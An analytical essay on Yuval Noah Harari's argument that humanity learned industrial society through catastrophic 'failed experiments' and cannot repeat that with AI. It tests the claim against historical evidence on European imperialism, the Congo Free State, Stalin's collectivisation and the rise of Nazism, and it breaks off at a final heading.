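# Harari's argument that humanity learned industry through failed experiments and cannot learn AI the same way

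## What Harari argues, and where he has said it

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and writes large-scale histories of humanity. He began as a specialist in medieval military history, as the historian Niall Ferguson notes in a hostile review, *The Doom Nexus* (2025), and became famous with *Sapiens: A Brief History of Humankind*. Penguin's author page, *Yuval Noah Harari*, lists sales of more than 55 million copies in 65 languages and a research post at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He developed his comparison between industry and artificial intelligence in two later books, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) and *Nexus* (2024). The fullest version is in *Nexus*, which Penguin Random House's page for the book describes as a history of how information has shaped human societies.

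Harari argues that people needed generations to learn how to live decently with industrial technology, and that along the way they tried imperialism, Nazism and Soviet communism, which did terrible harm. He thinks AI poses the same kind of problem, and that humanity may not survive another round of mistakes that large.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and spread in the nineteenth to much of Europe, the United States and Japan. Harari describes it as a revolution in energy. According to the summary of his account in The Victorian Web's *At heart, the Industrial Revolution has been a revolution in energy conversion*, people had long burned wood for heat and used wind and water for motion, but they did not know how to turn one kind of energy into another, so they had to work where the trees grew and the rivers ran fast. The steam engine turned heat into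 motion, so a factory could stand wherever coal could reach it. Millions of people left the land for the cities and began to live on wages. The steam engine's design did not determine who would own the factories, who would look after workers when they fell ill or lost their jobs, or how a country would get its raw materials, so people had to decide these things themselves.

### The argument in steps

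Harari makes his case in talks and in running prose. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. Industrial technology did not dictate any one social order. The old orders could not cope with it, and nobody knew how to build a good new one.
2. Societies found out by trying. Some of these experiments took in whole countries and continents, and killed millions of people before anyone gave them up.
3. AI will disrupt societies at least as much as industry did, and again nobody knows how to build a good society with it.
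4. The technology is now more powerful, so humanity might not survive a failure on the scale of the twentieth century's.
5. People therefore need time, and a way of learning that catches mistakes before they grow that large.

Harari's argument starts with the choices people make about technology. "Technology is rarely deterministic," he writes in *Nexus* (2024), and his example is surveillance in the 1970s. Denmark and Canada could have copied the Romanian dictatorship and hired an army of informers to watch their citizens. They chose not to, and did better than Romania on almost every social and economic measure. If the same tools can serve such different societies, people still have to choose which kind of society to build, and they can choose badly.

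The second step of the argument relies heavily on the word "experiment". Harari uses it to describe Stalin's and Hitler's regimes as they look from a distance, as attempts to organise an industrial society that failed and that other people could learn from. Neither man was testing a hypothesis within set limits and recording the result, and neither intended to stop if the results were bad. The comparison with AI works only if these failures taught something that people could not have learned with less harm. If plenty of people in 1900 or 1933 already saw what was wrong with conquest and dictatorship but couldn't stop them, the problem was less ignorance than power, and more time to think would not by itself make AI safer.

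Harari has also stated the fourth step in a stronger and a weaker form. In 2023 he said that humanity would not survive another failed experiment. In *Nexus*, a year later, he wrote that we have "less room for error". The weaker form allows learning by trial and error as long as the errors stay small. His own remedy seems to require this, since institutions can correct mistakes only after some have been made.

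### Tuition fees and conquest, 2018 to 2020

Harari makes a mild form of the comparison in the first chapter of *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018). He writes that the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution produced the new ideologies of the twentieth century, and that the coming revolutions in biotechnology and information technology will probably require "fresh visions" as well. He says liberal politics took shape to manage "a world of steam engines, oil refineries and television sets" and has struggled to keep up since. He also says engineers did more than political parties to direct the internet revolution, and asks readers whether they ever voted about it.

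The same chapter contains a theory of how societies learn. Harari argues that liberalism outlasted imperialism, fascism and communism by adopting some of their best ideas and practices. It learned from communism to value equality alongside liberty, and democracies came to provide schooling and health care at public expense. In this account liberalism learns by borrowing from its rivals, whereas *Nexus* puts the emphasis on being frightened off by their crimes.

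Harari describes the suffering involved in this learning in a longer passage, which the quotation site Quotewise prints under his name without naming a book. It almost certainly comes from *21 Lessons*, because the Basic Income Earth Network's *Review of "21 Lessons for the 21st Century" by Yuval Noah Harari* describes the same look back at the Industrial Revolution and its great new cities in that book. Harari argues that feudalism, monarchy and traditional religion could not manage industrial cities, millions of uprooted workers or an economy that never stopped changing. Humankind had to develop new models, including liberal democracies, communist dictatorships and fascist regimes. He says it took "more than a century of terrible wars and revolutions" to tell the good from the bad. He counts child labour in the coal mines, the First World War and the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 as only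 a small part of "the tuition fees humankind had to pay".

Liberal democracy is on this list as the experiment that worked. The list also includes child labour and the First World War, which nobody proposed as ways of organising industrial society; they were among the general harms of industrialisation. Harari's later lists include only systems with a name and a doctrine. This makes the lesson clearer but leaves out much of the ordinary misery of the nineteenth century, including the misery in countries that later became liberal democracies.

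The tuition metaphor is also gentler than anything Harari said afterwards, because a tuition fee buys an education. It fits the mood of the 2018 book, which tells readers to "tone down the prophecies of doom" and calls panic a form of hubris because it rests on the smug belief that one knows where the world is heading. Five years later he was describing AI as an existential risk.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, he drew another lesson from the same history. A few countries such as Britain and Japan industrialised first, Harari (2020) said in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, and went on to conquer and exploit most of the world. He warned that AI might likewise create unprecedented inequality between countries, on top of a growing gap inside each country between a powerful elite and a "useless class" whose work nobody needs. In the Davos speech,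 conquest happens because some countries get powerful machines before others do. By 2024 he was treating conquest as a mistaken theory about how an industrial society has to live. The two accounts call for different remedies, because a country with a head start may know exactly what it is doing, and teaching it better history will not stop it.

### Montreal and London, 2023

Harari used the words "failed experiments" at C2 Montreal, an annual business conference, on 24 May 2023. He appeared by video alongside Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal AI institute Mila. Both men had recently signed an open letter asking for a pause on AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced. Mila's write-up of the event, *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, reports his argument. He said it took many generations to work out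 how to build "relatively good industrial societies", and that there were "some terrible, failed experiments" on the way, Nazism and Soviet communism, which killed millions of people. He said a good society with AI is certainly possible but will take time, and that people must make sure they run no more experiments like those: "We won't get a second chance, we won't survive it."

In this version, Harari leaves out imperialism and mentions no successes alongside the failures, apart from that grudging "relatively good". He said humanity needed time "most of all". The pause letter was only weeks old, so an audience would have known roughly what he had in mind. He put saving democracy first because, he argued, only democracies have the checks and balances to use that time to identify and correct mistakes. Authoritarian regimes, in his view, believe in their own infallibility and would be worse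 at regulating AI.

Harari said AI was a special case because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself, unlike any earlier technology. But the measures he proposed were modest compared with the danger he described. He wanted a law against passing off bots as human beings, modelled on the laws against counterfeit money, and suggested that people sign a piece of paper in a physical building to open a social media account. These measures would protect the public conversation, but neither would stop a state from organising society around AI in a disastrous way. They relate to failed experiments indirectly, through Harari's view that a democracy whose citizens cannot tell whether they are talking to a person will lose the ability to notice its own errors.

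Four months later Harari debated Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who was then running another, Inflection AI. The debate took place in London on 11 September 2023, in collaboration with The Economist, according to the description of Harari's recording, *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023). Harari did not make the argument about failed experiments there; that wording comes from Montreal. In the subtitles of The Economist's full recording, he presents neither Nazism nor Soviet communism as an experiment in industrial society.

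Two exchanges in London come close enough to explain a mix-up. In one, the moderator, The Economist's editor Zanny Minton Beddoes, cited Harari's written claim that liberal democracy was born of the Industrial Revolution and asked whether it would survive a fundamental change in the economic system. Harari agreed with the premise and said that modern democracy also rests on newspapers, the telegraph, radio and television, because these first allowed millions of people across a country to hold a conversation. He said he knew of no large-scale democracy before the nineteenth century.

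In the other exchange, about jobs, Harari did not expect work to disappear in the next few decades, but he worried about the years of adjustment, saying "the transition period is the danger". He said that Hitler rose to power after three years of 25 per cent unemployment, and that AI could cause a comparable upheaval in the job market.

This argument is related to the Montreal one, but the danger in Montreal was that people would adopt a bad design for society because nobody yet knew a good one, while in London it was that an economic shock would break a working democracy, whatever its citizens knew. Harari makes both arguments separately in *Nexus*, where he returns to the German example when discussing automation. He writes that the Nazi Party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in May 1928, when the country seemed to be prospering, and that unemployment then climbed from about 4.5 per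 cent just before the crash of 1929 to almost 25 per cent by early 1932. A government that accepted only the London argument would spend its money on retraining and unemployment insurance, whereas the Montreal argument gives it a reason to slow the technology down.

### The C-minus in *Nexus*, 2024

The ninth chapter of *Nexus*, on democracies, opens with Harari's argument that new technology often leads to disaster, even when it isn't inherently bad, because "it takes time for humans to learn how to use it wisely". He is answering the common reassurance that people have feared every powerful new technology and we are still here. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, foresaw ruin, but industrialization went on to produce the most affluent societies in history. Optimists such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promise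 that intelligent machines will do even more good. Harari is willing to accept that things turned out well, but he objects to how people got there.

Modern imperialism now comes first among the "costly experiments" that follow. Harari says its champions believed that industrial economies depended on foreign markets and raw materials that only an empire could secure. Stalinism and Nazism come next, and he attributes them to leaders who took the First World War as proof that survival in an industrial world required total control. He stresses that in 1940 it was easy to believe that Stalin and Hitler had found the way to harness industry and that the liberal democracies were finished. For AI, this implies that the next failed experiment may well appear to be winning for a decade or two.

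He then describes the two world wars and the Cold War as a kind of debate between competing recipes for industrial society. In his account, all sides learned from one another, tens of millions of people died and humankind came close to destroying itself. He says the whole learning process had "hundreds of millions of victims", whereas in Montreal he had spoken of millions killed by two regimes. He doesn't break down the larger figure, but it presumably includes people whom the industrial powers conquered, dispossessed or starved as well as those they killed outright.

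Harari gives humanity "a C-minus" for its handling of industrial technology, which he explains as "Just enough to pass." The grade is provisional. It leaves out the effect on the natural world, for which he cites an estimate that up to 58,000 species go extinct every year, and he says a final judgment must wait until somebody builds an ecologically sustainable industrial society. A single grade for "humanity" also arguably obscures the difference between the people who suffered while the lesson was being learned and those who enjoyed the results.

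Harari asks how much harm people will do in learning to use AI and bioengineering, if learning to use the steam engine and the telegraph did so much. Must they go through another cycle of "global empires, totalitarian regimes, and world wars"? He argues that this century's technologies are far more powerful, so people have to meet a higher standard, and "We must do better this time." Here, as in 2018, he warns about AI and biotechnology together, whereas in Montreal he had applied the comparison to AI alone. His tone is stern, but he does not claim that a second failure would be the last.

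Harari's answer is what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, institutions that find and repair a society's own mistakes. He argues that liberal democracy did better than its rivals in the twentieth century because it had strong ones. Governments, courts, newspapers, universities, businesses and campaigning groups are all fallible and corruptible, so each must be suspicious of the others and keep watch on them. Each needs its own sources of information to do this. A newspaper that gets all its information from the government, for example, cannot expose the government's corruption. Harari recommends these institutions because he thinks nobody, including them, can foresee how AI will develop.

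Harari attaches a condition to this earlier in the book. If the computer network keeps evolving at an accelerating pace, errors will pile up much faster than people can identify and correct them. A court that needs three years to reach a verdict, for example, can do little about a system that its makers have replaced several times before the hearing. The plea for time that he made in Montreal is therefore part of the case for self-correction in *Nexus*.

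## Imperialism as an experiment in industrial society

Historians can check the belief that Harari blames for modern imperialism, that industry needed colonies, against trade figures, company accounts and tax records.

### Why factories seemed to need colonies

Lancashire's cotton mills had to import their raw cotton. Industrial countries also made more cloth and iron than their own people bought, and they had to sell the surplus abroad to pay for the food their townspeople ate. For much of the nineteenth century Britain found buyers easily because few other countries had factories. By the 1880s Germany, the United States and Belgium were competing with it, and several governments were protecting their own manufacturers with tariffs. If rivals were also seizing land overseas and closing it to foreign trade, a government could conclude that it should seize some before they did.

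In *On French Colonial Expansion*, a speech to the Chamber of Deputies in July 1885, the French politician Jules Ferry argued that German and American tariffs were shutting French industry out of its markets. He also argued that steam-powered warships could carry no more than two weeks' supply of coal, so a modern navy needed harbours all over the world where it could refuel. He said this was why France needed Tunisia, Saigon and Madagascar. He also told the deputies that "higher races" had a right over lower ones.

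Industry made conquest easier as well as more attractive. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by the historian Daniel Headrick, river steamboats took European forces deep into Africa and China. Malaria and other diseases had killed more than half of the Europeans on some early expeditions into the African interior. Quinine helped Europeans survive in the tropics, according to a review in Connections of a later Headrick book. Breech-loading rifles and the Maxim machine gun allowed very small forces to defeat large armies. Railways carried troops inland and brought crops and ore back to the ports.

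The economic explanation of empire goes back to *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), by the English writer J. A. Hobson. Hobson set out the imperialists' case, including their conclusion that empire was "not a choice, but a necessity", and then called it a delusion. He thought the real trouble was how unequally industrial countries distributed income. Workers could not afford to buy what the factories made, while the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home. The rich therefore looked for outlets abroad and pressed their governments to annex places where they had invested. Hobson's remedy was higher wages and taxes on unearned income. He noted that more than a quarter of the people in English towns lived below the level needed for bare physical health, so there would be no shortage of customers at home if they had money to spend.

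Lenin took over much of this in 1917 but rejected the remedy. He argued in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* that owners of surplus capital would always send it abroad for higher profits, and that a capitalism which used it to raise the living standards of the masses "would not be capitalism". His own figures fit the theory badly, because most of the money that French and German investors had abroad was in countries that neither France nor Germany ruled. Around 1910 each group had about 35 billion marks abroad. The French had 23 billion of this in Europe, mainly in Russia, and the Germans had 18 billion in Europe.

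If Lenin was right, imperialism was not an experiment, because capitalist countries had no alternative. Harari needs something closer to Hobson's view, in which the public was mistaken and could have chosen differently. But Hobson also thought the financiers behind the policy understood their own interests perfectly well.

### Did empire pay?

*Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (Davis and Huttenback, 1987) is the largest attempt to work out the British accounts. It compares the profits of 482 British-owned firms operating at home, in the empire and in foreign countries between 1860 and 1912. *Imperialism* (Balachandran, 1990), a review of the book, reports that in most sectors imperial firms were more profitable than the others until the early 1880s, then less profitable until the early years of the new century. Their returns thus fell just as the scramble for Africa began. Only about a tenth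 of Britain's overseas investment went to colonies it ruled directly, as opposed to self-governing ones such as Canada.

Davis and Huttenback then asked who bore the cost. Defence cost each British resident a little over £1 a year. They estimated that without an empire Britain could have spent at French and German levels and saved £0.63 of that. Subsidies, cheap loans and other help to the colonies brought the total cost of the empire to £0.95 a head. To find out who gained, they went through the shareholder registers of 260 companies. Aristocrats, other members of the elite and London businessmen favoured imperial shares most, while the middle classes paid more than their share of the taxes. On these figures, the empire moved money from the British middle class to the upper class, much as Hobson had suspected.

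The defence estimate is the weakest part. Balachandran objects that the navy protected ocean trade that Britain would have needed to protect even without an empire, and that Britain paid volunteers while France and Germany relied on conscripts. Avner Offer, in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, also criticised how profits were derived from company accounts, and argued that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany.

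In *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, the economic historian Patrick O'Brien concluded that Britain's spending on empire was neither sufficient nor necessary for its growth. He called the empire a costly alternative to social reform. A decade later, O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura (1998) extended the question to the rest of western Europe in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas*. They estimated that Britain's net gain from imperial trade after 1850 may have been as little as 2 per cent of national product, and judged the gain negligible for latecomers such as Germany, Italy and Belgium.

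They estimate what a country would have lost by giving up its colonies, so the answer depends heavily on what they assume would have happened next. Michael Edelstein assumed that independent colonies would have raised tariffs and grown more slowly, and he put Britain's loss at between 4.9 and 6.5 per cent of national income in 1913. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura treat this as an upper limit, because Edelstein also assumes that the workers and machines producing for the colonies would have been left idle. They point to Spain, whose exporters recovered quickly after it lost Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898. They also find it hard to name any colonial import from this period that Europeans could not have bought elsewhere at a similar price. This suggests that the belief Harari describes was false, at least while trade was fairly free.

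Earlier empires may have mattered more. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura accept that Europe would have been poorer and less industrial in 1815 without its previous four centuries of expansion. *Imperialism is not the foundation of economic growth*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, cites O'Brien's estimate that profits from trade with the periphery could have financed around 15 per cent of Britain's domestic investment in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The IEA calls this a sizeable contribution but clearly not the whole explanation.

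The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that profits are the wrong thing to measure. Britain was short of land, and in his view coal and the Americas together relieved the shortage. American cotton and Caribbean sugar replaced goods that would have required more farmland than Britain had. This is a serious argument that conquest and slavery were important to early industry, but it gives less support to the claim that a manufacturing country had to rule its suppliers. The United States had been independent for decades when it became the main source of cotton for British mills.

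### Rubber in the Congo

National accounts leave out what happened to the people on the other side of the trade. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, having persuaded other governments that he meant to end the slave trade there. The territory was expensive to hold. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, explains that in 1891 and 1892 he declared all its land and raw materials state property. The pneumatic tyre had just come on the market, demand for rubber was soaring, and the forests of the upper Congo had plenty of it.

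Leopold's state granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, a monopoly on rubber in large areas of the north. Their European agents earned more when they delivered more rubber. The agents had armed militias, the support of the state's army and official permission to use force. They set quotas and made village chiefs enforce them. When a chief refused, they killed him and replaced him with an outsider who would cooperate. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero 2016), an earlier version of the study, adds that people struggled to meet the quotas as wild rubber became scarce. The companies relied mainly on forced labour. Collecting rubber took hardly any equipment or training and the rivers carried it out, so they had little reason to build anything.

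Nobody knows how many people died. In 1904 Roger Casement, the British consul who investigated the system, put the number at up to 3 million. The writer Adam Hochschild puts it at 10 million, and one estimate exceeds 21 million. The range is so wide because nobody tried to count the whole population until the 1920s. In 1924 the population was about 10 million. Jan Vansina, a historian of the region, judged from local records and oral traditions that it had fallen by at least half between 1880 and 1920. A fall of half would mean a loss of 10 million from a starting population of 20 million, while a fall of a third would mean a loss of 5 million from 15 million. The highest estimate assumes a starting population of 30 million.

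Even the low estimates are large, but all of them are estimates of population loss, which includes more than killings. Hunger and disease caused many of the deaths, and births also fell. In parts of the centre and north-east, almost half of all women had no living child, apparently because venereal disease had made them sterile. The forty years in Vansina's estimate begin before Leopold's rule and end twelve years after it. Colonial writings also need some care, since Sanderson (2022), in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, finds that a fear of depopulation appears in most Belgian work on the subject.

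The companies had held the land for 14 years. Lowes and Montero looked for effects that survive today by comparing people on either side of the old concession borders. The borders followed river basins and do not match present political or ethnic boundaries, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside the former concessions had less schooling, less wealth and worse health. Village chiefs there were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected.

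The Congo fits one part of Harari's account well, since an industrial invention created the demand that drove the violence. But it is a poor example of an experiment in industrial society, because Belgium was already industrial when Leopold acquired the Congo, and he wanted revenue rather than a way to organise a society with factories.

### Was the experiment necessary?

Europeans were building empires long before they had steam engines. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura start their history in 1415, when Portugal took Ceuta in North Africa. Europe and its overseas possessions and settlements covered 55 per cent of the world's surface by 1815, 67 per cent in 1878 and 84 per cent in 1914. Industry cannot be the sole cause of this expansion, because more than half of it had happened before industry began to spread. But industry helps explain why the last stage was so fast and reached the interior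 of Africa, where Europeans had rarely survived before. Harari's claim can therefore hold if it is limited to this later wave, though some of the motives behind the wave were old. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think the appeal of empire around 1900 was "more atavistic and xenophobic than material".

Other countries industrialised without colonies. Hobson pointed at the time to Switzerland and Denmark, which had invested in education, scientific farming and specialised manufacturing instead (though Denmark did keep a few overseas possessions). Germany was a major industrial power before it took its first colony in 1884. Defenders of empire reply that such countries depended on a trading system that the British navy kept open, and got some of their raw materials from other countries' colonies. This is a fair point about the world economy, but it doesn't support the belief that each industrial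 country needed its own empire.

Harari could answer that most people did not look at the evidence, or did not believe it. Hobson complained in 1902 that no mere array of facts would dispel the "popular delusion", and Ferry's audience included many deputies who sincerely feared national decline. On this view, the belief that European countries needed colonies was the experiment's hypothesis, and the experiment's failure taught people something they had not accepted before. The best evidence for this is that European countries lost their empires after 1945 during the longest boom in their history, which would have made the belief hard to keep defending.

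The problem is that, apart from a few sales, European governments gave up no territory until after the Second World War, more than forty years after Hobson published his trade figures. They then left largely because war had exhausted them and the people they ruled were resisting. Meanwhile, the First World War had brought the false belief closer to true, because blockades and tariffs made a protected supply of food and raw materials a strategic necessity. Governments that feared losing access to markets had helped to bring about these restrictions.

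The lesson people drew also matters. "Empire does not pay" is a lesson for the conquerors, and it would lapse if conquest became profitable again. Georges Clemenceau drew a different lesson in his reply to Ferry two days after Ferry's speech, printed in Histoire coloniale et postcoloniale's *Quand Jules Ferry et Clemenceau s'opposaient sur la question coloniale* (2003). He said that German scholars had proved scientifically that the French were an inferior race, and that since then he had thought twice before calling any people inferior. He saw conquest as simply the abuse of the power that science gave some societies over others. He reached this view without calculating whether empire paid, and sixty more years of empire added victims but no further support for his argument.

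Those victims had not agreed to take part in any trial, and they could neither withdraw when it went wrong nor vote to stop it. Harari's earlier metaphor of tuition fees assumes that whoever pays also learns, but Congolese villagers suffered for a lesson about European economic policy. This is a moral objection to the word "experiment", and it also raises a practical problem for Harari's remedy. Britain and France had elected parliaments, courts and a lively press throughout these decades, but those institutions answered to citizens at home, who bore little of the harm. Outside pressure did eventually end Leopold's rule in the Congo. Casement and the journalist E. D. Morel publicised the killings in Britain, and the Belgian state took over the colony in 1908, twenty-three years after Leopold had acquired it. The Congolese remained under Belgian rule until 1960.

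## Nazism and Soviet communism as experiments in industrial society

Harari's word "experiment" suits Soviet communism better than colonial conquest, because the Soviet leaders meant to build a new kind of industrial society and had a plan for it. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, report that output fell by almost 40 per cent in the year after the revolution of 1917, mostly in the industries that the Bolsheviks nationalised. By 1921, after a civil war, income per head was 63 per cent below its 1913 level. Lenin then retreated with the New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants sell surplus grain and private traders do business again. The economy recovered quickly, although the recovery was still incomplete in 1928. The Soviet government had noticed a disastrous mistake and corrected it within four years, but Stalin later reversed the correction.

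### Grain for machines

In 1928 about 87 per cent of Soviet workers were in farming, but they produced only 48 per cent of national output. On these figures, a worker outside farming produced about seven times as much as a farm worker, so moving people into factories could be expected to raise output greatly. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) puts the farming share of workers at 74 per cent, which would lower the ratio to about three. Either way, there was a good economic case for industrialising.

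Stalin needed food for the growing cities and foreign currency to buy machinery, but peasants had little reason to sell grain at the low prices the state offered. From late 1929 officials forced them to hand over their land and animals and join collective farms, which had to deliver grain to the state even when the harvest was poor. The state fed the towns with this grain and sold some abroad. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than give them up, and millions left for the towns, where the new factories hired them. In the 1930s the police deported about 2.3 million kulaks, the party's name for better-off peasants.

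Historians estimate that between 5 million and 10.8 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Ukraine had the most deaths, while Kazakhstan lost the largest share of its population. The government kept exporting grain during the famine, though in smaller amounts. Zhuravskaya and colleagues also count about a million political executions under Stalin, more than three quarters of them in 1937 and 1938, and nearly 1.6 million deaths in the labour camps. Including a second famine in 1946, they count a total of 11.7 million deaths between 1922 and 1952, excluding the Second World War. Two thirds of these deaths are from the famine of 1932–33, for which they use the midpoint of the estimates.

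### Was Stalin necessary?

Soviet output grew fast. According to Cheremukhin and colleagues, output per head rose by 80 per cent between 1928 and 1940, while pig iron production rose 4.5 times and electricity production nine times. Ordinary people saw little benefit from this growth. The first Western economists to study Soviet consumption found that it did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s, though some later estimates are more favourable.

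To find out whether the growth required Stalin's methods, Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski modelled an economy with two sectors, farming and everything else. In the model, obstacles that economists call wedges keep workers and capital from moving to where they would produce most. If factory workers earn far more than farm workers, for example, something must be stopping people from leaving the farms, and the wage gap measures the size of that obstacle. A planned economy has no market wages to compare, so the economists calculated which wedges would have led a market economy to use labour and capital as the Soviet Union did. They could then substitute another economy's wedges and estimate how Russia would have grown.

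With tsarist Russia's economic distortions ("wedges") and productivity trends, the model economy grew about as much as Stalin's did. Stalin moved people and capital into industry faster, but productivity fell below the tsarist trend, by 10 per cent in farming and 7 per cent in manufacturing, which cancelled the gain. Most of that gain came from removing the effects of monopolies in tsarist industry. A tsarist economy without those monopolies would have done considerably better than Stalin's.

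The economists also considered two other paths. With the wedges and productivity of Japan between the wars, Russia would have grown substantially more than the real Soviet Union. A continued NEP would have easily outperformed Stalin's economy if productivity had risen 2 per cent a year, Japan's rate at the time. If it had risen 0.5 per cent a year, the tsarist rate, Stalin's economy starts behind the NEP but catches up by the end of the 1930s and may overtake it, although people would still have been better off under the NEP.

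These results make it hard to argue that growth required the famine, but they do not settle the question. Guriev co-wrote both the studies and the survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues that summarises them. The survey also covers a study by Korolev, who estimated how Russia would have developed without the revolution, using countries whose economies had moved with Russia's before 1917. His estimates generally imply that Russia would have been poorer at the end of the 1930s than the Soviet Union was, though they become less reliable the further they run from 1917. Japan is also an awkward example of a gentler path, since it invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937.

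Stalin's defenders argue that his methods were necessary to survive Hitler, because the factories of the 1930s built the tanks that beat Germany. A model of economic growth can't settle whether they are right. But even if they are, it doesn't follow that his methods were necessary for learning how to live with factories.

Anyone who knew about the famine could have condemned it in 1933, but the planned economy took much longer to judge. Soviet income per head grew in parallel with America's until the early 1970s. Annual growth fell from 3.4 per cent in the 1950s to 0.7 per cent in the 1980s, while Japan and Finland caught up with the rich countries. The planned economy does resemble an experiment, because well-informed people disagreed about the result for decades. It also ran for more than forty years after the last famine, so the famines were not needed to show that central planning leads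 to stagnation.

Other communists repeated the policy despite the Soviet famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government forced Chinese peasants into communes to pay for industry, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed. People can learn from a failed experiment only if they can find out that it failed, and Soviet officials had denied their famine for decades while everyone could see their steelworks.

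### Unemployment and the Nazi vote

Nazism is harder to describe as an experiment in industrial society. In London, Harari himself blamed Hitler's rise on three years of 25 per cent unemployment, which is roughly right as an average. *Arbeitslosenquoten von 1921 bis 1940*, a table from a 1978 handbook by Petzina, Abelshauser and Faust, gives unemployment as 14 per cent of the labour force in 1930, 21.9 per cent in 1931 and 29.9 per cent in 1932. The rate among trade union members was far higher, reaching 43.7 per cent in 1932. The official monthly count of the unemployed in *Die Entwicklung der Arbeitslosigkeit im Deutschen Reich* rose from 3.2 million in January 1930 to just over 6 million in January 1933, the month Hitler took office.

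But the Nazis broke through early in the rise in unemployment. In September 1930, when unemployment was still about half of its later peak, they won 18.3 per cent of the vote, up from less than 3 per cent in 1928. The United States also had very high unemployment in these years without a comparable turn to extremists.

The unemployed were not Hitler's strongest supporters either. Because Germans voted in secret, researchers have to infer who voted for whom from local totals, which can easily mislead. If the Nazis did well in a district with many unemployed people, the votes may have come from neighbours who still had work. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) first calculated the minimum and maximum number of people in each group who could have voted Nazi in each district. In a district with 247 domestic workers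 and 635 Nazi voters, for example, anywhere from none to all of the domestic workers could have voted Nazi. They then used statistical patterns across the whole country to estimate where the true number probably lay within that range.

King and colleagues found that most groups swung towards the Nazis by similar amounts, much as happens in ordinary elections when voters punish a government. The unemployed swung less, and when they turned against the government they mostly chose the Communists, who offered them more. The Nazis did best among people whom the slump had made poorer but who were unlikely to lose their jobs, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and relatives helping on family farms. King and colleagues estimate that 44 per cent of Protestants supported the Nazis but only 16 per cent of Catholics, whose Church backed the Centre Party and discouraged them from supporting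 the Nazis. They warn that no method can recover individual votes with certainty, and one of their results, for self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment, goes against their theory.

Government cuts probably made matters worse. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compares about a hundred cities and a thousand districts over four elections. The Nazi vote was higher where the cuts and tax rises were larger, even between neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. Cities that cut health spending more also had higher death rates. Unemployment was clearly linked to the Nazi vote in only one of three versions of the main city comparison, and across districts the link was, if anything, negative.

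Harari's claim is stronger when applied to the Depression as a whole than to the unemployed alone. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a study of 171 elections in 28 countries by de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, found that the far right gained more from long slumps than from a bad year or two, which fits his emphasis on three years. Mass unemployment also hurt people who kept their jobs, through pay cuts or lost customers. But if shopkeepers and farmers were the voters most likely to turn to Hitler, more generous unemployment insurance would have reached only some of the people who needed reassurance.

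### Defeat, hatred and the choices of a few men

The Depression does not explain why so many Germans chose this party in particular. After the First World War the victors imposed reparations that initially came to 260 per cent of Germany's 1913 national output. Germany never paid them in full, but the resentment lasted. The debt also contributed to Brüning's cuts, which in turn contributed to the Nazi vote. He believed that visible suffering would persuade other countries to cancel the debt.

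In a summary printed in Swissinfo's *Vote for Hitler “normal” in economic context*, King and his co-authors name a shift towards nationalism and antisemitism alongside the economic causes. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the cuts had a larger effect on the Nazi vote in places with a Jewish community. This suggests that hardship and prejudice reinforced each other, but it does not show how many people voted Nazi out of hatred of Jews.

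Hitler needed more than votes to become chancellor. The Nazi share fell from 37.3 per cent in July 1932 to 33.1 per cent in November, as Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, began to ease the cuts and the economy showed signs of recovery. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933, after Papen persuaded him that conservative ministers could control a cabinet with only two other Nazis in it. By then German governments had been ruling largely by decree for almost three years. A different decision by a handful of men that winter might have kept Hitler out of power, even with the same factories and unemployment.

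Harari could reply, with some justification, that the First World War was itself a product of industry, and that Hitler drew a conclusion from it about how an industrial country had to live. A British blockade had helped to starve German cities during the war, and Hitler believed that Germany could not rely on trade to feed an industrial population and so had to conquer farmland in eastern Europe. Much the same belief had driven the scramble for colonies. But at home the Nazis mostly left factories in private hands, and their economic programme before 1933 combined public investment, cheap credit and self-sufficiency, which other governments also tried. And although the Nazis used railways and factory methods to murder about six million Jews, they did it out of racial hatred, not as a mistaken answer to any problem of industrial society.

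Nor did the Nazis ever give up their experiment of their own accord. They fought until other countries' armies overran Germany.

### Factory laws and clean water

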